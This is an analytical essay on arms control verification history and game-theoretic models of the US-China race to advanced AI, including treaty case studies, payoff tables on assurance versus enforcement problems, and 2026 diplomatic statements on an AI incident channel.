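*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) explains why states may fail to agree even if both would gain from restraint and neither is holding out for better terms. Arms are expensive, and rivals could in principle negotiate the same outcome without paying for them. To trust such a deal, each state needs to see enough of the other's forces to know that it is complying. But an inspector who can count a country's missiles may also learn where they are and how to destroy them. If inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also make a state too vulnerable, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

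In the earlier enforcement table, a state that is sure of its rival's restraint will cheat unless it faces at least a one-in-three chance of timely detection. Suppose that every ten percentage points of detection expose the state to harm worth 0.5, whether or not it cheats. The necessary inspection then does about 1.7 of harm, so joint restraint is worth 2.3, still slightly better than the 2 it gets from a race. If the harm is 0.7 for every ten points, joint restraint is worth less than 1.7 and the state refuses to sign. To an outsider it would look like a government in deadlock, although it would accept restraint if inspectors could learn less. Gan's model of an AI pause leaves out this harm because it includes only the resources that monitoring uses up.

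Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three settings: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the competition among great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. An online appendix shows that the main results still hold when both sides can arm.

The theory is hard to test against the suspicion that states refuse inspection because they plan to cheat, since a frightened government would keep inspectors out too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) recounts that the Soviet Union rejected inspections under SALT I, citing espionage, which Americans could easily dismiss as an excuse. But Chayes and Chayes note that when Moscow finally accepted almost unlimited inspection in 1987, the United States backed away from its own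 earlier demand for it. Evidently the United States, after pressing for openness for years, also had things it did not want inspectors to see.

### Four treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States voiced its suspicions, but the programme continued until defectors described it and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

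This is the clearest failure of the four, but it may not have been purely an enforcement problem, because the motive for the violation is uncertain. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed that the United States really gave up its biological weapons programme after announcing in 1969 that it would. If their superiors shared that belief, inspections in the United States might have helped. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe persisted after the Cold War. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, partly because it feared for its defence and commercial secrets.

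The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors checked the declarations, mostly by counting and measuring. Each side also had thirty monitors living beside a former missile assembly plant in the other country, where they watched what left the plant but did not go inside. The complete ban also made cheating easier to spot, because a new missile needs flight tests and any test at a banned range would be a violation.

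The parties destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, but 26 years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile. On-site inspections had ended in 2001, so the accusation rested on American intelligence. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, though the timing of the accusation leaves some doubt. Russia denied the charge, years of talks failed to settle it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Detection had worked reasonably well but did not bring Russia back into compliance, and withdrawal, the only strong response available, removed the limit on both sides. An essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences is more positive about the broader record, crediting American verification and timely responses with helping to deny Russia a clear military advantage from its violations of arms agreements.

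The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, cut their long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent and their warheads by about 40 per cent. Its text was as long as a telephone book. The parties exchanged data on their weapons, shared information from missile tests, and carried out an annual quota of inspections.

The United States did not expect to catch every breach of START. Officials in the Carter administration had described adequate verification as the ability to identify significant evasions in time to respond effectively, and their successors judged START in much the same way. This standard suited nuclear weapons because each side had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little, and a violation large enough to matter would have taken years and left many traces. Neither country is widely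 thought to have attempted such a violation. START's record is therefore little evidence of how well the treaty would have worked against a country determined to cheat, or with a technology that let a small violation produce a decisive lead.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required members to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out. Members reported their own figures. Poorer countries had more time to comply and, from 1990, received money for the extra costs. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so a country could not let others make the cuts and then take over their export markets. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss the deadline, the other members supported financial help but also sought limits on its exports.

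Both camps can cite this success as evidence. The patience with late reports and the money for poorer members fit Chayes and Chayes, while the trade restrictions penalized countries that stayed out. Downs and colleagues doubt that the original protocol required much, citing economists who found that it largely codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make. That criticism applies better to the first target than to the complete phase-out, and an easy first step may have made the harder one possible. Trade restrictions lower T for a government tempted to stay out. Once most of its trading partners have joined, joining may be its best choice too, so the threat of restrictions can work without anyone imposing them.

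### What the record leaves out

Governments signed all four of these treaties. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the deals that needed the most revealing inspections were never signed, so the signed ones make inspection look more acceptable than it usually is. If Downs and colleagues are right, governments also avoided deals that would have been hard to enforce. Under either explanation, the unsigned deals are likely to be the ones most like an ambitious agreement on AI.

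The deep nuclear cuts under INF and START don't clearly support either camp. They seem to refute Downs and colleagues, since the parties made large reductions without any formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so fast that its earlier arms building is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. This is plausible, but it also means that one of the best available tests can't count against their theory.

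A state's compliance with a treaty does not show why it complied. A 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia limited deployed warheads but had no verification system of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once START, an earlier treaty, expired, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because its arsenal was so expensive to maintain. An observer who saw only the falling number of warheads might have credited trust or deterrence instead. Counts of violations also omit any that nobody has discovered. Baker thinks that few nuclear programmes have stayed secret, partly because states want rivals to know about a deterrent. That reasoning is less reassuring about germ weapons, which the Soviet Union hid for years.

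### What carries over to AI

Baker studied, mainly under contract for OpenAI, whether nuclear verification could serve as a model for agreements on large-scale AI training. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its standard agreements concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and no state is known to have diverted a significant quantity of material from a declared facility. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which the inspectors missed. Part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to declared sites, and the outside world learned how far the programme had advanced only after the 1991 war.

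Governments responded by negotiating stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit almost any location under certain conditions. Baker finds no known major failure under them. But they have faced few serious tests, and inspectors still depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspicious sites. An agency that could inspect every declared data centre would likewise need outside information to find undeclared ones.

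Baker concludes that governments should develop ways to check AI chips without exposing the data and software on them, and should set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can later expand. Both ideas have precedents in nuclear inspections. Under New START, the successor to START, inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid the design. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and widened over decades. Baker argues that with such preparations, the main foreseeable difficulties would resemble ones that governments have already managed.

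That conclusion covers only training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and radioactive, and obtaining them in usable form is the hardest step in building a bomb. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, but Baker concedes that algorithms and data are harder to track. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. No comparable test can establish in advance that an AI system will not cause harm. The nuclear experience would therefore apply much more to an agreement that limits the number of chips than to one that requires models to be safe.

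Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they argue that states tolerated nuclear inspections because a visit to a power plant revealed little about the rest of their armed forces. The economy and the military both use AI, often in the same form, so inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using them. They say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Their argument is strongest against agreements on what models can do or how armies use them. Baker's proposal would limit inspectors to seeing the chips and a record of their activity, but secure methods for doing this still need development.

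AI inspections may also need to be faster than nuclear ones. The IAEA schedules its routine inspections at intervals of one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Doubts about secret sites take longer to resolve. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had both the standard agreement and an Additional Protocol. Governments can tolerate these open questions when a bomb programme takes years. If an AI breakout left only a few months to respond, an equally careful investigation could end too late for the other side to act.

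## Is the race to advanced AI an assurance problem or an enforcement problem?

People who model the AI race disagree about whether it is an assurance problem or an enforcement problem. In most of their models, two rivals choose between speed and caution, the winner gains an advantage, and an accident could hurt everyone. They disagree about the payoffs, especially T, what a side gets by racing while its rival holds back. The race is an assurance problem if T is less than C, the payoff from joint restraint, and an enforcement problem if T is greater than C.

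This line of work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, competition leads development teams to trade safety for speed, and a team's loss from a catastrophe could never exceed the value of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that limit, and its model then allows for a stable agreement to hold back.

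### The dangers of a race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman grant two premises to those who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. They argue that anyone who accepts both premises should fear the race itself.

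One danger of the race is war. A superintelligence that could disable a rival's nuclear forces would threaten the rival's survival, so the rival would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but the project's construction, power use and staff would be hard to hide. A rival that expected to win might hold off too, but the race would then be too close to leave time for safety. If the rival's spies could steal the work, the project's lead would shrink, and if they couldn't, the rival would have more reason to attack.

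The second danger is loss of control. A gradual advance would give rivals time to catch up or attack, so only a sudden jump in ability is likely to bring a decisive advantage. That jump would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system. Even if its makers did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their state had over other states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that an American monopoly could bring preventive war or empower a dictator at home.

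Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would not build superintelligence if it trusted its rival not to. A treaty would then seldom need enforcing, and the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

Much of this argument is about R, the payoff when both sides race, but whether the problem is one of assurance or enforcement depends on T, the payoff from racing alone. A state racing alone would be under less pressure to cut corners. It would still have to fear an attack, but that threat is a form of enforcement, and it deters only if the other side can find the project in time and is willing to strike. If that threat is what keeps T below C, the payoff when both sides hold back, the treaty depends on enforcement. The danger of domestic tyranny also applies to a state racing alone, but a leader who expects to be in charge may not count it against racing.

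Their own numerical example also shows how much the United States might have to trust China before holding back. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too.

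### Models in which racing alone can pay

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce the question to a single comparison. They assume that exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline is more likely to come first, but if either country accelerates, both suffer extra harm from accidents, misuse or conflict.

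Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent. The expected gain from accelerating, G, is a quarter of the difference between first and second, or 2. Call the shared loss K. If K is 1, then C = 6, T = 7, R = 5 and S = 3, and the countries have an enforcement problem. If K is 3, then C = 6, T = 5, R = 3 and S = 1, and they have an assurance problem. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if G is greater than K and what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game if K is greater than G, though their title names only one of these cases.

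The confidence threshold in this model is G/K, which is two-thirds when K is 3 and approaches certainty as K falls towards G. Two countries just inside the assurance class would therefore need almost complete confidence in each other. Abraham and colleagues say that countries need robust ways to verify each other's commitments even when their incentives favour cooperation.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma more directly. In its formula, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out accidents because the paper treats strategic defeat as an immediate risk and misalignment (AI pursuing the wrong goals) as a later one. A state therefore always loses security by slowing down alone. This conclusion holds for governments that see the risks this way, but the formula isn't evidence that they do.

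*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, includes sabotage as an option. The United States and China would have the fastest economic growth if they cooperated, but in the one-shot game the dominant policy for each is to sabotage the other. Root then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when Root adds cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Both RAND papers thus start with a prisoner's dilemma that a larger shared danger can resolve.

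Dasdan shows that, for any number of developers, universal acceleration is the only stable outcome of a single round if two conditions hold. Each developer must do better by accelerating no matter what the others do, and all must prefer universal restraint to universal acceleration. Among identical developers, these conditions are also necessary, so universal acceleration is not the only stable outcome if, for some number of restrained rivals, a developer would gain nothing by accelerating. Dasdan had the proofs checked by computer, but the claim about AI depends on the payoffs. In an accompanying index, which combines Dasdan's own ratings, transformative AI scores as a worse coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons.

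### The argument that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, answers two advocates of racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that no arms control agreement on superintelligence would be stable because "breakout" was too easy. The commentator Hunter Ash argued that nuclear restraint depends on retaliation, and that a country could no longer retaliate once a rival had built superintelligence. On this view, restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

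The essay's author replies that the builder's own accident can take the place of retaliation. Let W be the value of winning with an AI under control, H the harm of losing control, and L the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, nothing changes, and each gets 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − L)W − LH. That is below 0, and the race is an assurance problem, when

L > W / (W + H).

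The critical chance is 50 per cent if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, which is roughly the level Ash had in mind. It is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm of coming second is not in the formula, because a lone builder can't come second. Fear of losing can therefore make a state race only if it doesn't fully trust its rival.

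### How a change in perceived risk changes the problem

A version of this model with numbers close to the earlier tables shows the change of class. Joint restraint is worth 4 to each side. Winning safely is worth 6, coming second to a safe winner is worth 0, and a loss of control costs both sides 14. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A lone racer then gets

T = 6(1 − L) − 14L = 6 − 20L.

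If both governments estimate L at 5 per cent, T is 5, as in the earlier enforcement table. If a serious accident then persuades both that L is 15 per cent, and nothing else changes, T falls to 3, as in the assurance table. The problem changes from enforcement to assurance as L rises past 10 per cent, where T equals C.

| Perceived chance of losing control | T | R | S | Problem | Confidence threshold |
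|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 2.15 | −0.70 | Enforcement | None |
| 11% | 3.8 | 1.13 | −1.54 | Assurance | 93% |
| 15% | 3.0 | 0.45 | −2.10 | Assurance | 72% |
| 25% | 1.0 | −1.25 | −3.50 | Assurance | 43% |

At a perceived risk of 11 per cent, neither government would betray a partner it fully trusted, but each would race if it saw more than a 7 per cent chance of betrayal. The change from an enforcement problem to an assurance problem therefore does not make a treaty much easier until the perceived risk is well above the boundary between the two.

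Both governments also have to change their minds. If only one comes to believe the risk is 15 per cent, both still race, as in the mixed case described earlier.

The value of coming first affects T much as the risk does. With L still at 5 per cent, cutting the value of a safe win from 6 to below about 4.95 would also bring T under C.

Lowering the payoff for coming second does not change T, but it raises the threshold, as in the earlier assurance table. At a 15 per cent risk, the threshold rises from 72 to 87 per cent if coming second to a safe winner is worth −10 instead of 0.

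The threshold also depends on how much one side's accident hurts the other. If an accident left the bystander with 0 instead of −14, the threshold at a 15 per cent risk would fall from 72 to 60 per cent, because staying out of the race would offer some protection. When an accident would ruin everyone, staying out offers no protection, so a state that expects its rival to race may as well race too.

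This helps explain why a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone in the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The winner takes nearly everything and the catastrophe strikes both sides, so its size doesn't affect whether a player delays or deploys. A larger catastrophe does expand the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Similarly, in RAND's model, if the rival is accelerating, K falls on both countries whatever a country does, so only G affects its choice. A shared danger therefore encourages restraint only in a state that thinks its rival might hold back.

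### Replies to the essay

The essay's model gives a lone builder and two racing builders the same chance of losing control. This is doubtful, because much of the case against racing is that haste makes accidents more likely. Suppose a government thinks a race would carry a 15 per cent risk, but that it could reduce the risk to 5 per cent by building alone. In the example above, R is then 0.45, as in the 15 per cent row, but T is still 5. This government has an enforcement problem even though it fully accepts the essay's account of the dangers of a race.

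If a government put the risk of a joint race at 25 per cent, R would be −1.25, below the −0.70 it would get by standing aside for a careful rival. The game would become Chicken, in which each side threatens to keep racing so that the other will back down. Warnings that a joint race is dangerous can leave governments just as tempted to race alone, or even encourage one to announce that it will never stop. An argument for restraint has to persuade governments that racing alone is dangerous too.

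Another reply is that joint restraint may be worth less than the essay assumes. The essay gives it a payoff of 0 because nothing happens, but governments may expect AI to bring medical advances and economic growth, and see a halt as a loss. If joint restraint were worth 2.5 instead of 4 in the example, a 15 per cent risk would no longer remove the temptation, because T would still be 3. The essay acknowledges in a note that at a very low risk, the race can become a deadlock if losing is less bad than winning is good.

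A reader of the essay objected that winning the race might be as good as a catastrophe would be bad. For example, a leader might think fast progress will decide whether they die of old age or live almost indefinitely. The author replied that most government decision-makers don't take life extension into account, though heads of AI companies might. If company heads do, companies could face an enforcement problem while their governments face an assurance problem.

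Ash's point also still has some merit. Retaliation against a nuclear attack is close to certain, but an accident is only a possibility, and a confident builder may believe that its own engineers will prevent it. The essay shows that racing need not be a prisoner's dilemma. It is less convincing about how the race looks to participants, and its author concedes that verification and assurance remain the hard part.

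### Unequal rivals and what they know

The models discussed so far treat the two sides as equally strong, but Roussel and colleagues let one be ahead. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses develops more slowly but safely. They call the cautious choice a moratorium, but in their formulas one state still wins when both pause. Their results are therefore better evidence for careful development than for a complete halt, and the same is true of RAND's baseline pace.

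They find four strategic "worlds", depending on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good a safe win would be. In one case, the winner takes everything, the states are evenly matched, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels they illustrate. Their formulas then imply that both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, which makes this an assurance problem. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

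Now suppose that one state would win 95 per cent of the time if both paused, and that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a win is good. The leader pauses even if the other races, because it will probably win anyway and prefers to win safely. The laggard races because it has little hope of winning otherwise. It would pause too only if a catastrophe were at least 3.9 times as bad as a win is good. Reassuring the laggard would achieve nothing, since it already expects the leader to pause. Getting it to pause would take a penalty for racing, or a share of the benefits large enough to make second place attractive.

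A small lead is more dangerous for both than a large one. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) that information about capabilities can therefore raise or lower the risk. A state has less reason to compromise on safety if it learns that it is far ahead or far behind, and more reason if it learns that the race is close.

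The formulas of Roussel and colleagues can produce both effects, although in their model only the leader relaxes. Suppose it is equally likely that the states are level, that A is far ahead, or that B is far ahead. "Far ahead" again means a 95 per cent chance of winning if both pause. If a catastrophe is half as bad as a win is good, two states that know only these odds will both race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If they learn their true positions, they still race when level, but a state that is far ahead pauses, and the average risk falls to about 7 per cent.

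If a catastrophe is as bad as a win is good, the same disclosure can do harm. Two states that don't know their positions can now both pause, with no risk of catastrophe, because racing would gain them too little on average. They still need to trust each other, because it is also stable for both to race. Once they learn their positions, states that are level both race, a state that is behind races too, and the average risk of catastrophe rises from zero to about 7 per cent. An inspector could avoid some of this harm by reporting only whether each side is keeping an agreement, as long as the report doesn't also reveal who is ahead.

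### When rivals can respond

A state that accelerates in secret gains only if it reaches its goal before the other side reacts. Abraham and colleagues model this as a repeated game. Each round, AGI either arrives or doesn't, and once one country has accelerated, both accelerate in every later round. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. If the pace doesn't affect what the countries earn before AGI arrives, they can sustain restraint when K is greater than hG. With G at 2 and K at 1, the one-shot game was an enforcement problem, but in the repeated game restraint can last if h is below one half. As AGI comes closer, h rises and the same agreement may fail.

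The model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explicitly includes the speed of detection. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, and the first state to break it has some chance of winning the race that follows. If monitors find violations quickly, that chance may be close to 50 per cent. Suppose winning is worth 2, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. With a 50 per cent chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth at most 1 on average, so any risk of catastrophe makes it worse than keeping the agreement. If slow detection raises the chance of winning to 90 per cent, breaking the agreement is better than keeping it unless the risk of catastrophe is above 44 per cent.

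*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the most detailed treatment of rivals who respond. In its model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

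At low risk, the firms race. This is a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because two racing firms earn more than two that keep pace with safety, so verification could not help. At intermediate risk, both firms prefer to keep pace with safety, but racing is also stable, as in an assurance problem. At high risk, racing no longer makes sense, whatever the rival does, because even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by slowing down for a while.

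The enforcement problem arises because a firm that can hide its internal progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate risk, Fudenberg and Koh find a maximum delay beyond which neither firm can be relied on to hold back. With the growth and discount rates from one of their illustrations, and a constant hazard whenever AI is ahead of safety, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes this maximum delay about seven times as long. At high risk, the firms can keep holding back however long the delay. But when progress is hidden, both firms racing remains a stable outcome at every level of risk, so they would still need some assurance that both were going to slow down.

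### What the models cannot show

All these results depend on payoffs that the modellers chose, as does Gan's model of a pause agreement. Such models can show which beliefs lead to which problem, but not what a president or a chief executive believes. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent risk in their model from surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly share such concerns, but a government can worry about a technology and still think winning matters more.

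The two sides' conduct doesn't show which problem they face either. Joint racing is a stable outcome of both problems, so two sides that are spending heavily and hurrying could be in either. Evidence that people are racing also doesn't establish that racing serves them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor, and compares the difficulty of making this point to that of denying that a group of champions playing chess is a chess tournament.

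Governments also don't have a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration is also competing to stay in office, and may value a gain before the next election more than the country's long-term safety. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and assess the risks in the same way, though they recognise that real countries may withhold some of what they know.

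Two leaders who read the same safety report and agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent could still face different problems if one thinks catastrophe is much worse, compared with victory, than the other does.

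## How can one government tell what another wants, and what does a mistake cost?

A government can't observe its rival's payoffs. It has to infer them from speeches, budgets and treaties, and the rival knows it is being watched.

### Why promises reveal little

Suppose A announces that it will restrain. In the assurance table, A wants B to believe this if it is true, because A gets 4 if B restrains and 0 if B races. But A also wants B to believe it if A has secretly decided to race, because A gets 3 if it races alone and only 2 if both race. Since A gains by persuading B either way, the announcement gives B no reason to think A is more likely to restrain. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff or bind anyone.

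The argument requires only that T be above R, which is also true in the enforcement table and the deadlock example. A government would therefore make the same promise whether it was willing to keep to a limit, tempted to break one, or opposed to any limit at all.

Talk can still help two governments that are already almost sure of each other, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than a promise. A government that openly refuses to slow down gives its rival a reason to race, so a government hoping to lull its rival would keep quiet. But the leader who refuses may be talking to voters at home, or trying to make the rival back down, as in a game of Chicken.

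### Steps that cost something

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a government can convince a rival that doubts its word by sending a costly signal, here meaning a step that a sincere government would take but one planning to cheat would not.

A simplified version of his model uses the payoffs from the earlier tables. Two governments divide a training cap into two stages, the first covering a share s of what is at stake and the second covering the rest. Each government is either willing (T = 3) or tempted (T = 5), and each thinks the other is equally likely to be either. If they faced a single all-or-nothing choice, even two willing governments would race, because the 1/2 chance that the other is willing is below their threshold of 2/3. With two stages, a willing government can restrain in the first, then restrain in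 the second only if the other government also restrained in the first.

Let s be the share of the stakes covered by the first stage. A tempted government expects 2 + 1.5s if it cheats at once, and 3.5 − 1.5s if it restrains in the first stage to win trust and then cheats in the second. It does better by waiting whenever s is below 1/2, because most of the stakes are still to come. A willing government expects 3 − s from restraining in the first stage and 2 + 0.5s from racing, so it will take the risk of restraint only if s is at most 2/3. A first stage that covers between half and two-thirds of the stakes therefore separates the two kinds of government, because only the willing one restrains. Both would restrain in a smaller first stage, and neither would in a larger one.

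The range of workable sizes for the first stage narrows as suspicion grows. If each government sees only a 2/7 chance that the other is willing, the first stage must cover exactly a third of the stakes, and below that level of trust no first stage works. Jervis advises breaking a bargain into small steps, but a government learns very little about whether the other is willing from a step that puts very little at risk.

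Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without requiring the West to make cuts in return. A leadership that planned to attack Western Europe would have been very unlikely to give up tanks it needed.

A signal of good intentions works only if sending it is harder for a government that means to cheat than for one that means to comply. Expense alone doesn't ensure this. Frightened and ambitious states both pay for large armies, so a rival learns little about a state's aims from its military spending.

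### Two ways to be wrong

Jervis described the two possible mistakes in an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his deterrence model, the danger is that an aggressor will think its opponents weak. Concessions then invite further demands, as concessions to Germany did in the 1930s. In his spiral model, both sides mainly want security, and each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility. Threats then make a frightened state more dangerous, which is how many people explain the outbreak of war in 1914. The two models imply opposite policies, and which one is right depends on what the other side wants. The deterrence model fits a rival in an enforcement problem, and the spiral model fits one in an assurance problem.

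Suppose A has the assurance payoffs and must choose between holding back first, in public, and pressing ahead. If A holds back, a fearful B will do the same and A gets 4, but a tempted B will press ahead and A gets 0. If A presses ahead, either kind of rival will too, and A gets 2. A therefore loses 2 if it mistakes a fearful rival for a tempted one, or the reverse, so it should hold back if it is at least 50 per cent sure that B is fearful. If S, the payoff for holding back alone, is −10 instead of 0, A loses 12 by trusting a tempted rival and needs to be about 86 per cent sure.

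The two mistakes also differ in what A can learn from them. If A holds back, it can tell from B's response which kind of rival B is. If A presses ahead, either kind of rival will race, so A doesn't learn which kind B is, though it may well take B's racing as proof that B was always hostile. A government can hold this mistaken belief for years without seeing evidence against it.

With good monitoring, A has less need to choose between reassuring B and deterring it. A can offer to show restraint for as long as B does, which can reassure B if it is afraid and deter it if it is tempted to cheat.

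### What American and Chinese leaders have said

In 2025 an interviewer asked the American vice president, JD Vance, whether the United States would consider pausing advanced AI development if the risks became intolerable. He replied that he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes his answer as an example of the "assurance dilemma". The answer fits that reading but also fits others, because a government would worry about pausing alone whether it was willing to pause if its rival did or tempted to keep going anyway. It would have been more revealing to ask what the United States would do if it knew that China had paused.

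Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes him in its report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and offers two readings of the remark. Chinese cooperation might change the American position, or the position might stay the same whatever China did.

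President Donald Trump went further on 24 September, when President Xi Jinping visited the White House. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). If he was right about both countries, they would be in deadlock. But Xi said the same day that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

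Trump's remark is better evidence than Xi's. Trump gained nothing with Beijing by making it, whereas any Chinese government would have had reason to say what Xi said, whether or not it planned to slow down, because a country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down. However, Trump may have been addressing American voters and companies.

Chinese officials have also set out positions on how AI rules should be made. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (*China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026, from the state news agency Xinhua). On 16 November, asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, his colleague Mao Ning said that AI is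 the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it (Zeng Yue, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). A government could just as easily take these positions because it wants American technology as because it wants fair rules.

A post by the state broadcaster CCTV before the September talks was more specific, and many observers took it as a list of Chinese conditions. The Center for American Progress describes two: the sides should distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition, and the United States should first show that any rules bind its own companies, including through outside audits. A government afraid of exploitation would ask for this, but so might one looking for a reason to refuse. Because the conditions are specific, the United States could test China's motives by meeting them. If China still declined, deadlock would look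 more likely.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the talks left out chip export controls. By 26 September, both governments had announced an agreement. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a China-U.S. AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November.

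The White House statement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), was nearly identical but replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use this name, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Berkowitz also points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

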